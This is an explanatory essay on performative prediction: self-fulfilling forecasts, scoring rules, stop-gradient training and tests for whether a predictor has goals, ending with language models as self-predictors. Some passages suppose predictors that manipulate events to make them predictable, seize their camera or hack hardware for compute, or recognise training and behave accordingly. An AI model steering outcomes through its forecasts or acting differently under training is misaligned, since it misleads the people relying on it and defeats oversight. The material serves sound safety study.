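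For a single event, a different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that do this by raising the penalty for a given mistake exponentially as the forecast rises. Keeping the error below one percentage point when the slope can reach 1 requires penalizing a small misreport near 2/3 about 17 million times as heavily as the same misreport near 1/2. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one range and a few cents in another, and they prove that any rule with such a guarantee has the same defect. A predictor trained under such a rule might forecast much worse in the range where penalties are small. The rule would still favour one extreme fixed point over the other.

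With three or more outcomes, even this imperfect solution is unavailable, because for any given limit on the forecast's influence, no proper scoring rule can make the worst-case error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model with two outcomes. Chan also finds that strictly proper rules fail to stop experts from manipulating events, but constructs a simple class of rules that does prevent manipulation. This result relies on particular forms of influence. Boeken and colleagues prove that without restrictions on how the forecast affects the outcome, the usual kind of scoring rule can't guarantee accurate forecasts.

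To see how much this might matter, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 1,000 randomly chosen linear response functions. They dropped 52 functions because the computation took longer than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.100, with a median of 0.076. A distance of 0.1 could mean, for example, that a forecast is seven points too high on one outcome and seven too low on another. The best-scoring forecast was farther from the accurate forecast, by 0.152 on average, because it also changes the true probabilities.

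These figures show that the problem is not limited to specially constructed curves, but they should not be read as estimates for real forecasts. Nothing suggests that depositors or voters respond like a random linear function, and many real forecasts have much less influence on what they predict.

Boeken and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by scoring only the distance between the forecast and the probabilities it produces, which for squared error means keeping (p − q)² and dropping the variance. Estimating this requires two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, that follow the same forecast, because the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages to (p − q)². All accurate forecasts then get the same average score, which is better than that of any other forecast. The newspaper would no longer have a reason to prefer a forecast of 0 or 1 to one of 1/2, and something other than the score would have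 to settle what it prints.

### Training that ignores its own influence

Most training procedures do not search the whole range of forecasts. They adjust the predictor in small steps that reduce its loss. The rate at which expected squared error changes with the forecast is

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The first term reflects the forecast moving closer to or further from the truth. The second reflects the forecast changing the event. A *stop-gradient* removes the second term, so each adjustment treats the event's probability as fixed, even though the next forecast will change it. It is named after a machine-learning software command that blocks this kind of adjustment.

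In the example where 0.6 is the only accurate forecast, the first term is zero at 0.6, so training with a stop-gradient settles there. The second term is −0.05, so training that included it would raise the forecast to 0.65.

Ordinary training on recorded outcomes has a built-in stop-gradient. The predictor outputs a probability, an outcome arrives, and the software calculates how a slightly different forecast would have changed the loss on that outcome, but not how it would have changed the outcome itself. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the average adjustment then equals the first term.

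A forecast is *performatively stable* if this process can stop there, meaning that no other forecast would score better against the probabilities this one has produced. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best forecast against fixed probabilities is those probabilities, so a forecast is stable if and only if it is a fixed point.

*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes the same situation as a game between two parts of an oracle. One part chooses the forecast that best matches the oracle's beliefs, and the other updates those beliefs to account for the forecast. The game is in equilibrium, meaning neither part can improve its own result, only when the forecast is a fixed point. If the part that chooses the forecast could move first and anticipate the update, it would go back to maximizing the score.

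An agent that follows causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, could face this game too. If its prediction sits in a safe while identical copies advise depositors, the prediction affects nothing, so the agent has no causal reason to shade it towards a more predictable outcome. But once the agent knows what it will forecast, it also knows what the copies have told people, so it will stick with a forecast only if it matches the result of that advice. An agent that follows evidential decision theory would treat its forecast as evidence about the copies and choose the number with the best expected score.

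Other common training methods undo the effect of a stop-gradient. In policy-gradient training, a system tries varied forecasts and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that scored well. A system can also learn to estimate the score each forecast leads to and output the forecast with the highest estimate. Both methods reward a forecast for its effect on the event. Even if each learner has a stop-gradient, developers may test many learners and keep the one with the lowest total loss, which favours learners that make their subjects predictable. You therefore can't tell from a predictor's training objective alone which kind of answer it will give. Of two systems trained to minimize log loss, one can move towards accurate forecasts and the other towards forecasts that are slightly false and easier to fulfil.

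Prediction markets come close to fixed points for a different reason. Treutlein and colleagues model a market whose published forecast is a weighted average of its traders' forecasts. A trader with a thousandth of the weight has about a thousandth of the influence over the event, and so has little to gain from distorting it. Nearly all of the trader's score therefore depends on accuracy.

### Where repeated correction ends up

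Training with a stop-gradient leads towards an accurate forecast, but it doesn't determine which one when several are possible. In the bank example, the newspaper's first forecast determines whether its forecasts end at 0 or at 1. That first forecast may come from data unrelated to the newspaper's present readers. Suppose two newspapers learned to forecast from old records, before anybody paid attention to their predictions. One has records from a calm period, with runs in 30 per cent of the weeks, and the other has records from a crisis, with runs in 65 per cent. If they then acquire identical readers, both will become more accurate as they correct their forecasts, but the first newspaper's forecasts will keep its bank safe and the second's will cause its bank to collapse.

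Whether a forecast settles also depends on the size of the corrections. The traffic forecast that circled between 0.3 and 0.7 settles at 1/2 if each correction goes only a tenth of the way, passing from 0.30 to 0.34, 0.37 and 0.40. Small steps also work in the fashion example, where the forecast never settles under full corrections. It rises from 0.30 through 0.35, 0.41 and 0.47 to the accurate value of 3/4. With small enough steps, a forecast for a single event rises wherever f(p) is above p and falls wherever it is below, and when f is continuous it can't jump across a fixed point. So the predictor reaches the accurate forecast if there is only one, or the first one in the direction it is already moving if there are several.

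Armstrong calls his averaging oracle "deluded" because its forecasts don't account for their own influence. The forecasts change less as the record grows, since the hundredth outcome moves the average by only a hundredth of the gap between them. Below the repelling fixed point at −2, outcomes are lower than the forecasts, so the forecasts fall to the bottom of the range, while above that point they rise to 4. The starting forecast is random, and 30 per cent of the range lies below −2, though early noise can push a run across −2.

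A forecast of 4 is right on average, but its loss is 16, far worse than the loss at the accurate forecast of −2. The oracle's average loss was lower while it was still learning than after it had settled. The training procedure does not detect this because each correction compares the forecast only with the outcomes it produced, not with those of a different forecast.

An accurate prediction can also lead to a good or a bad result for people. Armstrong imagines a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and is willing to give up to £2,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the amount, then writes a new cheque for £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero, and the charity gets nothing. If the donor instead adds £1, up to the maximum, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000.

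Neither result depends on the size of the original cheque, or on whether the change is a pound or a penny. If the donor could also impose fines, the accurate prediction would move down to the largest possible fine. Each version has only one fixed point, so the predictor isn't choosing between accurate answers, and the harm comes entirely from requiring an accurate answer. Counting any prediction within £1 as correct would not restore the link with the original cheque, because every amount would then qualify.

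Armstrong finds such a donor implausible, since people usually decide the size of a large gift for reasons that a forecast hardly affects. He worries more about forecasts that suggest a new course of action. Suppose the owner of a company with a steady profit of £100,000 asks an AI to predict next year's profit. If the AI predicts zero, the owner may assume that disaster is coming and close the business. If it predicts £10 million, the owner may cancel every ordinary project and stake everything on the one gamble that could earn that much. Either forecast could come true, though neither is close to the profit the company would have made without a forecast.

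Whether a predictor would find such answers depends on how well it can explore them. Armstrong thinks a simple predictor with a long record of ordinary forecasts is unlikely to find a highly manipulative one. But a learner may pick up a little about how people respond from each small self-fulfilling forecast, and he fears this could gradually lead to more manipulative ones.

### Copying a distribution

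Many predictors, including language models, learn to draw samples from a distribution instead of giving a single best forecast. The post *Predictors as Agents* originally argued that training would make such a system steer events towards whatever is easiest to predict. In its example, a predictor learns from a camera in an AI laboratory whose staff consult its predictions. Bob, who works there, suspects that his colleague Alice is plotting against him. If the system predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she supports him. The post argued that the system would predict whichever outcome gave it the better score.

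The author later added a note to the top of the post calling this argument wrong. Suppose the system currently draws future A with probability 0.7 and future B with probability 0.3, and whichever it draws comes true. The data it learns from will then contain A 70 per cent of the time. If w is the probability it gives to A, the part of its log loss that depends on w is

−0.7 ln w − 0.3 ln(1 − w),

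which is lowest at w = 0.7. The system already matches its target, and training leaves the weights alone.

This is true even if B is much easier to predict in detail. Suppose that filling in the details adds an average log loss of 2 for A and 0.5 for B. The details then add 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.55 to the total, whatever w is, because 0.7 and 0.3 are now frequencies in the data. Training can lower the total by improving the description of A, but not by drawing A less often. By contrast, a predictor that searched for the best expected score would find that always drawing B would cut its total loss from about 2.16 to 0.5.

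In practice the weights may drift, because each round of training uses a finite sample, in which A might appear 72 or 69 per cent of the time. This drift follows the same process as Pólya's urn and has no built-in direction. If it continued until one future disappeared, A would survive about 70 per cent of the time, because it started ahead.

The retraction does allow for one systematic influence. Learners reproduce some patterns more readily than others, and the author expects this bias to end up giving simpler fixed points more weight. For example, if A is complicated and the system sometimes garbles it, so that each round of training weakens A by 2 per cent relative to B, then B would overtake A after about 42 rounds.

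In the discussion under the post, its author expected training to favour futures whose probabilities are easy to compute, but not futures with less randomness. For example, a sequence of fair coin tosses is as random as possible, but its probabilities are trivial to compute. Conversely, the last digit of a huge calculation is certain, but a system with limited computing power may have to guess it. So a predictor of this kind could still shape events in a consistent direction, though that direction would come mostly from its prior rather than from the score.

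### A program with two stable forecasts

A commenter on the post offered a small program that distinguishes these procedures. In a slightly simplified version, the program reads a forecast of the probability that it will output 1. If the forecast is above 0.3, it outputs 1 with probability 0.9. Otherwise it outputs 0. The only accurate forecasts are 0, which has an expected log loss of zero, and 0.9, which has an expected log loss of about 0.325.

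A predictor that searches the whole range for the lowest expected loss picks 0. Another predictor starts at 0.5 and moves 1 per cent of the way towards the true probability at each step. Its forecast is above 0.3, so the true probability is 0.9, and the first step takes it to 0.504. After 100 steps it is at about 0.75, and after 460 it is within half a percentage point of 0.9. Its loss there is much higher than it would be at 0, but it never tries a forecast below 0.3, so it gets no evidence of this. If it had started at 0.25, it would have gone to 0.

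The commenter's own version uses a reflective oracle and estimates each step's result by sampling a million universes. It also starts at one half and rises to the answer with the higher loss. The commenter concluded that a procedure for finding fixed points need not minimize expected loss, and thought that a neural network would behave similarly in this case.

Removing the stop-gradient wouldn't change the result in this example. The response function is flat on both sides of its jump, so its slope, and therefore the second term in the training formula, is zero at every forecast the predictor visits. The predictor has to compare forecasts that are far apart to discover that 0 scores better. Training by small steps can therefore miss opportunities to influence the world that a search would find, even when it includes the forecast's effects.

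Search can also happen inside a trained predictor, as in Maxwell's example of a beam search that keeps only consistent stories. We can then infer little about the system's answer from the small steps of training, because the search makes the large comparisons that training did not.

### Whether the best predictors would plan

The post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, labelled as working notes, argues that very capable predictors would contain such a search and use it to plan. A consequentialist in this sense pursues its objective as an expected utility maximizer does and considers every route to it. The post begins with a system scored on how well it predicts what a camera sees. The system's best possible strategy would be to seize the camera and feed it a blank image forever.

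One response is to train the system only on recorded data and never act on its outputs during training, so that manipulation never earns a reward. The author accepts this but doubts it is enough. A general predictor makes thousands of small internal decisions, such as which inputs to examine, which calculation to run first and when to stop, and training has shaped all of them to improve accuracy. If the system later discovers that it could get more computing power by hacking its hardware, or make an event predictable by announcing it, using these options too would be the natural extension of its training. The author presents this as a reasonable default assumption but is not confident it would happen.

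A commenter objected that the argument starts with a fully formed, confined planner, whereas real training fits a model to past observations and extends it to new ones. If part of the model began to make slightly worse predictions now to make later ones easier, the later ones would get no easier on recorded data. The worse predictions would raise the loss, and training would weaken whatever produced them.

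The author replied that a weak planner would not yet know how to do anything except predict well, and that a strong one would realise it was in training and behave accordingly, so training would not remove it at either stage. The commenter answered that training also doesn't rule out a system that predicts perfectly in training and afterwards shows only a picture of a paperclip, but that this is no reason to expect one. The commenter added that between the weak planner and the strong one there should be a clumsy one that sometimes mistakes training for the real world, sacrifices accuracy, and gets corrected.

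The two also disagreed about systems that learn from the outcomes of their own forecasts. The commenter argued that training reduces a predictor's loss only relative to the best loss any model could achieve in the same world, so the predictor gains nothing by making the world more predictable, which lowers both losses. The author pointed out that a predictor could also close this gap by filling its input with noise, so that no model could do better than chance. The commenter replied that training would not settle on that strategy, because as long as some pattern remained in the input, the next small correction would reward the predictor for learning the pattern, not for adding noise. This is the stop-gradient argument again, and it also fails when developers select whole systems by how well they score.

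I think the commenter has the better argument about planning over several forecasts, because giving up accuracy now for easier predictions later lowers the score in a way that training can detect. The objection is weaker against a predictor that considers only the effects of its present forecast. On recorded data the forecast has no effect, so the slope of f is zero. The best-scoring forecast is then also the accurate one, and a predictor that searches for the best score makes the same predictions as one that looks for fixed points or ignores its influence. Training would correct a mistaken belief that it had influence, but would not penalize a predictor that correctly believed it had none, even if that predictor would use influence if it had any.

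No amount of recorded data can therefore distinguish these predictors. They behave differently only after release, when people begin to act on the forecasts. Until then, the learner's prior determines which of them training produces.

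## When a selection rule counts as a preference

Suppose "no run" and "certain run" would be equally accurate if printed, and a newspaper's prior leads it to print "no run". Depositors then leave their money in the bank, just as they would if the newspaper had wanted to save the bank. Whether the newspaper has a preference about runs depends on why it printed "no run", which the forecast alone doesn't show.

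### Why one answer proves nothing

Any system can easily be described as preferring whatever it does. Suppose a newspaper tosses a coin each week and happens to get "run", "no run", "no run", "run". Under a utility function that gives 1 to that exact sequence and 0 to every other, the newspaper perfectly maximizes expected utility. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from the research group AI Impacts, points out that any history of behaviour has a utility function like this. The group's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches.

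Both pages discuss an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, which *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximizing one doesn't show that a system has a goal. The comment accepts this but says it misses an important connection between consistency and goals.

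The connection comes from *coherence arguments*. According to these, whatever you care about, you do best by giving it consistent numerical values and maximizing the expected total. If you would pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for a banana, you can end up three pennies poorer with the same banana. AI Impacts sees this as a force towards goal-directed behaviour. But the argument starts from what a system already cares about. A newspaper that cares only about accuracy loses nothing by tossing a coin between two equally accurate forecasts, so nothing pushes it towards a consistent preference for or against bank runs.

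### One ranking across many questions

A better sign of a preference is a single ranking that explains many answers. Suppose the newspaper covers twenty banks, and each will survive if the newspaper prints "no run" and fail if it prints "certain run". If the newspaper prints "no run" for all twenty, a ranking that puts calm above panic explains every answer. Choosing each answer by flipping a fair coin would produce that result about once in a million tries.

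*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) similarly asks how likely it is that a policy performs as it does on a given utility function by accident. On its measure, the worst possible policy can score as high as the best. A newspaper that printed "certain run" for all twenty banks would therefore look just as goal-directed. The paper notes that some people would rather call such a policy negatively goal-directed, and gives a version of the measure that treats it that way.

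*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares two ways of generating policies at random, one more goal-directed than the other, and measures how much more likely the observed policy is under the first. In a simplified version for the newspaper, the first method picks "fewest runs" or "most runs" at random and applies it to every bank, while the second tosses a coin for each bank. Twenty calm forecasts have a probability of 1/2 under the first method and 1/2²⁰ under the second, a ratio of 524,288. For a single bank, the probability is 1/2 under both methods and the ratio is 1, so one forecast is no evidence of a goal.

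The result depends on which goals the first method can pick. If it picked at random from a million goals, one for each possible sequence of twenty forecasts, both methods would make every sequence equally likely and the ratio would be 1 again. So a ranking explains the answers only if it is much simpler than a list of them.

Some patterns of answers fit no ranking. Suppose the newspaper is asked about two banks at a time, exactly one of which must fail, and its forecast determines which. If its answers save bank A over bank B, B over C, and C over A, no ranking of the three banks fits them.

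### Changing the wording

A forecast of "no run" is printed as 0. A newspaper that counts up from 0 and stops at the first accurate forecast will therefore print "no run" for all twenty banks, regardless of how a run would affect depositors. Asking instead for the probability that each bank will *survive* the week reveals this, because 0 then means failure and the same rule makes all twenty banks fail. A newspaper that printed "no run" because it ranked that outcome higher would save the banks under either wording.

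An experimenter can also reverse the order of the options, swap their labels or translate the question. A system acting on a preference chooses an option for its outcome, so a change that keeps the outcomes the same shouldn't affect its choice.

A system that fails this test may still have a preference. It may have misread the new wording, and people fail such tests too. Patients accept an operation more readily when the surgeon quotes the survival rate instead of the death rate, though they care about staying alive either way. It therefore helps to measure how much the choices change. If a system chooses calm 95 per cent of the time under one wording and 80 per cent under another, the wording affects its choices, but most of them still follow the outcome.

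Passing the test doesn't prove a preference either. A newspaper that learned from decades of mostly quiet weeks may lean towards calm under every wording, because it learned what weeks are usually like and not just how they are described. It might still do so even if a calm week now would lead to a disaster later.

### Choosing an answer for its effects

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offers a criterion that deals with this case. In *self supervised learning and manipulative predictions*, he calls a system goal-seeking if it uses its model of the world to predict the effects of its own output and chooses that output partly for those effects.

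His main example is a system that fills in missing words. Engineers ask it to name a promising material for solar cells, then train it on journal articles about whichever material it names. The system is choosing between pyrite and hematite. In this example, articles about pyrite tend to be implausible nonsense, while those about hematite are clear. If the system judges whole stories by how coherent they are, the nonsense articles that would follow may count against pyrite. It would then answer "hematite" partly because of the articles the engineers would train it on next.

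Suppose the system gives pyrite a probability of 0.6 and hematite 0.4, but rates the pyrite articles only a tenth as plausible as the hematite ones. Multiplying by plausibility gives weights of 0.06 and 0.4, so hematite's probability rises to 87 per cent. A commenter called interstice objected that the strangeness of the pyrite articles is no evidence against answering "pyrite", since articles about pyrite are certain to follow that answer.

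Byrnes agreed that the reasoning was illogical but thought a system that relied on rough shortcuts might still reason that way. When a reasoner learns that a likely event causes an unlikely one, it should normally raise its estimate of the unlikely event's probability, but it may instead lower its estimate for the likely event.

A system can also favour hematite without making this mistake if it searches for the single most likely complete text. Suppose pyrite's 0.6 is spread evenly over 500 slightly different articles, while hematite's 0.4 belongs to a single article. Each pyrite article then has a probability of 0.0012, so the search picks the hematite article. As interstice noted, drawing a text at random from the whole distribution avoids the problem, since pyrite would still come up 60 per cent of the time.

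Looking ahead is not enough to make a system goal-seeking. To choose between "a" and "an" after "I bought", a predictor has to consider the word after that. If somebody has already written the sentence, the predictor's guess cannot change the later word, which is only evidence about the earlier one. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, similarly says that a language model isn't exercising agency if it considers which words could follow only to predict the next word better, and not to influence what it will receive later.

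Butlin's own condition for agency is that a system's outputs must result from learning that was sensitive to their *instrumental value*, meaning how much they help the system do well over a whole series of interactions. An image classifier doesn't meet the condition, because training compares each label with the correct one and no label affects which picture comes next. A game-playing system trained by reinforcement learning can meet it. If a move earns no points but leads to a position worth ten points, training raises the move's estimated value, and the system learns to make it for the sake of what follows.

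On this view, a language model trained only to predict text is not an agent, because its guesses never change the text it learns from. Butlin notes that developers sometimes add reinforcement learning afterwards, in which case this reason no longer applies. The condition also generally excludes systems that try several options and keep the one that gives the highest reward, if their choices never change the situation they face next. Armstrong's oracle, which tried eleven forecasts and kept the best, resembles these systems, although it chose its forecast based on what had followed each one.

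A system can meet Byrnes's criterion for goal-seeking without having a preference about bank runs. One commenter pointed out that the prediction "You aren't going to think about ice cream" makes itself false, and that a useful system would avoid such predictions. A system that avoided it by predicting its effect on the reader would be goal-seeking under the criterion, but its goal could simply be accuracy. Likewise, a newspaper that predicts how depositors will react to each forecast uses those reactions to find which forecasts would be accurate. It has a preference about the bank only if it also uses them to choose among the accurate forecasts.

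### A policy that adapts

A system's internal predictions can be hard to see, but an experimenter can change the world and watch what the system does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change that price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it.

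Their simplest worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can choose left or right, but there is ice, so it goes where it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left the chance is 0.30. So it chooses right.

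An experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability 0.1. The two chances swap, and once the mouse has learned this from repeated trials, it chooses left. If the experimenter instead leaves the cheese alone and makes the mouse slip three times out of four, left is again the better choice, because a mouse that chooses left will usually slide right. If both changes happen together, right is best again. A mouse that went right out of habit would choose right in all three cases.

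In another experiment, the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that its goal was the cheese and its position mattered only as a means to get it. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into a procedure for identifying a system's decisions and goals. They prove that the procedure works under several assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available policy and can learn about the experimenter's changes.

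The definition also separates having an influence from aiming at it. Some designers have proposed scoring an online content recommender on the clicks a model of the user predicts, so that it has no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if developers built the model from earlier users' clicks, it reflects how recommendations changed those users. If people began to respond differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a system may still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

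Whether something is an agent can depend on how much an observer counts as part of it. If somebody replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat won't adapt, so it isn't an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, the reinforcement learning process is an agent, but the trained system with frozen settings generally isn't. Butlin disagrees and counts the trained system as an agent because of how it learned.

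A forecaster can be an agent too. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a *critic* forecasts the reward from each action and an *actor* takes the action with the best forecast. The procedure identifies both as agents and gives the critic the goal of minimizing its squared error. The critic influences what happens because the actor follows its forecasts, much as the newspaper does through its depositors. A modeller who didn't treat the actor as an agent could wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence the reward.

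A newspaper that corrects its forecasts each week would print different numbers if the depositors changed, but this may only show that it adapts to stay accurate. To test whether it has a preference about bank runs, the experimenter has to change what the forecasts lead to while keeping the same forecasts accurate.

Kenton and colleagues also assume that an agent choosing between equally good policies takes whichever comes first in a fixed order, so that it never switches without a reason. A newspaper whose only goal was accuracy could use such an order to choose between "no run" and "certain run". Its choice would then be consistent, but the order would not be one of its goals.

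### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981) takes a more permissive view in *True Believers*. He describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. In the *physical stance*, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the *design stance*, we use what it was built to do, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. In the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

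Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this last method predicts reliably and in great detail really has beliefs. The method works on people, chess computers, thermostats and even clams, which we can predict will keep their shells shut until they are convinced that danger has passed. An electrician once applied it to lightning, telling Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one.

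The intentional stance still demands more than the tailored utility function does, because it has to predict new behavior. A function that fits every twitch so far doesn't predict the next one, but someone who assumed that the counting newspaper wanted calm would correctly predict all twenty of its answers. The assumption would fail only when the question changed to survival. Someone taking the design stance would then do better, by predicting that the newspaper will print the lowest accurate number.

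*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter standard, the *unity condition*. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food identifies something the behaviours have in common that a chemical explanation leaves out. A thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism each time, so saying it has a desire adds little. The counting newspaper is like the thermostat, because one simple procedure explains everything it prints.

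### Five newspapers and one bank

The four tests can give different results for selection rules that select the same forecast. In the original bank example, the outcome is equally predictable whether the probability of a run is 0 or 1. To break that tie, suppose a run remains possible even when everybody is calm, so that the accurate forecasts of its probability are 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Five newspapers know this and choose among the three forecasts differently.

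- The first uses a random number generator, started from an arbitrary number called a *seed*.
- The second counts up from 0 and prints the first accurate forecast it finds.
- The third prints the answer that its prior treats as simplest, which after years of quiet weeks is that the quiet will continue.
- The fourth prints the forecast that makes the outcome most predictable.
- The fifth prints the forecast that leads to the fewest runs at all banks together.

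A newspaper that chooses by counting, by the prior or by a wish for fewer runs prints a forecast of 0.1. A newspaper that seeks predictability prints 1, because a run is then certain, whereas a forecast of 0.1 leaves a variance of 0.09.

| Selection rule | One ranking explains many answers | Choice follows the outcome when wording changes | Chooses for predicted effects | Adapts when effects change |
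|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | No | Only by chance | No | No |
| First answer found | Yes, under one wording | No | No | No |
| Simplest answer | Yes | Yes, if the prior is about outcomes | No | No |
| Most predictable outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fewest bank runs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns cover only the choice among accurate forecasts, because all five newspapers might use predicted effects to find those forecasts.

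Two experiments give the results in the last column. Suppose a deposit guarantee removes the remaining chance of a run in a calm week, while a new rescue fund saves one panicked bank in ten. The accurate forecasts at the two ends are now 0 for calm and 0.9 for panic. Calm has become the more predictable outcome, so the newspaper that seeks predictability switches from panic to calm. The newspapers that choose by counting, following a prior or minimizing runs chose calm before and still do.

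Now suppose the original depositors behave as before, but customers of three other banks move their money into this one unless the newspaper forecasts a run with probability 1. If they do, those three banks fail. The accurate forecasts for the first bank are still 0.1, 0.5 and 1, but a forecast of 0.1 now leads to an average of 3.1 runs in total, and a forecast of 1 leads to only one. The newspaper that minimizes runs therefore switches to 1, while the newspapers that count or follow a prior keep printing 0.1.

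The prior makes some outcomes seem more likely without making the system act to bring them about. Of all the cases, it is the most misleading, because it can produce a consistent lean towards calm that survives every change of wording, which an observer who never changed the consequences could easily mistake for a preference.

Whether a simplicity rule counts as a preference depends on when the system applies it. The newspaper in the table decides what is simplest before working out what each forecast would cause. If it first worked out what week would follow each forecast and then chose the forecast that led to the simplest week, it would be ranking outcomes by simplicity, and the rule would pass all four tests. A bias towards simple hypotheses can therefore act as a preference for simple outcomes if a system uses it to compare the consequences of its own answers.

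Predictability counts as a preference without any such change. A search for the best expected score can make predictability a goal even if the designer never intended it. This preference goes beyond a concern for accuracy, since all three forecasts are equally accurate.

This preference has little to do with what depositors want. The newspaper would cause a run to remove a 10 per cent doubt about the outcome. Once the deposit guarantee and the rescue fund were in place, it would save the bank for the same reason. Passing the tests shows that a system ranks outcomes, but it may rank them by a feature that nobody else cares about.

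### What habits can do

Someone might object that the tests miss what matters, because an arbitrary rule can affect outcomes as much as a preference can. Suppose a newspaper covers a thousand banks a year, and for each bank a forecast of either 0 or 1 would prove accurate. If the newspaper chooses by coin toss, about 500 banks will fail, usually give or take 30. If it starts at 0 and publishes the first accurate forecast it finds, no banks will fail when it is forecasting runs, and all thousand will fail when it is forecasting survival. Choosing a run 55 per cent of the time would add about 50 failures a year compared with the coin toss.

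This is the best argument for saying that whatever settles a predictor's answers works as a goal. The effect can be large and always in the same direction, and people who lose their savings are just as badly off whether a habit or a goal caused the loss. Readers can't see the danger in the newspaper's record, because every forecast was accurate.

But a habit has a consistent effect only while circumstances suit it. If half the questions are about runs and half about survival, the counting newspaper will ruin about 500 banks a year, no more than the coin would. The newspaper that minimizes runs will still save all of them. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett on patterns in human affairs that persist through effectively random disturbances, and that we describe in terms of beliefs and desires. A commuter who finds one road closed takes another and still gets home.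 Of the two newspapers, only the one that minimizes runs shows this kind of pattern.

The difference also affects how easily operators can correct a problem. They can cancel a habit based on order by shuffling the order. Shuffling wouldn't stop a system that was trying to cause bank runs. If operators stopped asking it about banks, it might try to cause runs through another self-fulfilling forecast, such as one about the central bank's lending. It would need enough knowledge and influence to do this, so a preference alone doesn't make a system dangerous.

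A process that selects habits can adapt even when no single predictor does. If developers regularly test many predictors and keep the best scorer, its fixed habits may happen to make events predictable. If people then change how they respond and one habit stops working, the next round of testing will favour another that works. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the predictors and the selection process together could be an agent. To find any preference for predictable events, an experimenter would have to change how the depositors respond and then repeat the selection.

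## Language models that predict their own behaviour

Unlike the newspaper that settles bank runs by counting up from 0, language models exist. They resemble the predictor in the argument quite closely, because developers train them to predict text and then let them write it. Whether a model's forecast can influence what it forecasts depends on the stage the model has reached.

### What the output can change at each stage

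In *pretraining*, developers adjust the network until it is good at predicting how each document continues in a huge collection of books, articles, code and web pages. Somebody has already written the next word, so the network's prediction can't change it, and the response function is flat. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the resulting *base model* as an extremely good predictive model of the texts it learned from.

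In *generation*, the model predicts each next word without being limited to a set of options, and the software draws a word from that prediction and adds it to the text the model has to continue. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to starting a reply with "Yes" and 0.4 to "No", and the software happens to draw "No". The model then has to continue from "No", most likely with a list of reasons for refusing. A reader would think the model answered "No" for those reasons, although the software drew "No" before the model produced them.

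Developers can also set a *temperature*, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. With two possible words and a temperature of T, the response function is

f(p) = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

At T = 1 this equals p. At T = 1/2, a forecast of 0.6 produces the word 69 per cent of the time, and the only accurate forecasts are 0, 1/2 and 1, as in the bank example. The slope at 1/2 is 1/T, which is 2 here, so the middle fixed point repels. At T = 2 the same three forecasts are accurate, but the middle one attracts and the outer two repel. So T, which is set outside the network, helps determine how uncertain the next word remains.

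In the third stage, the model writes an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If graders reward only "No", the probability of "No" rises towards 1, and the model's forecast of its own answer becomes certain and correct. Its probabilities now reflect what has earned reward rather than estimating how somebody else's text continues. If "Yes" and "No" earn the same reward, earlier training still influences which one the model gives.

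### Actions and goals as kinds of belief

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026), an essay from the MATS training programme for AI safety researchers, bases its account of agency on the generation stage. It argues that a language model is entirely a predictor, with no underlying utility function. On this view, the model's outputs are claims about which world best fits the text so far, and they become actions when the surrounding software turns them into emails or commands.

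The author also expects capable models to develop a model of themselves. A chess player who notices that the opponent has overlooked an undefended piece will move quickly and casually, because a long pause might give the opportunity away. To do this, the player has to imagine being watched. Training on human feedback similarly rewards a model for anticipating what users expect, including what they expect of the model.

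In this account, an *action* is a belief that becomes more likely to be true if the predictor holds it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action because the drinker's arm moves whenever the drinker believes it. A *goal* is a belief that the predictor thinks probable and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" isn't a goal because the drinker can't influence it, and "I will freeze" isn't one because the drinker thinks it unlikely. FixDT and active inference treat actions in much the same way, but each also includes a way to rank outcomes, which these definitions lack.

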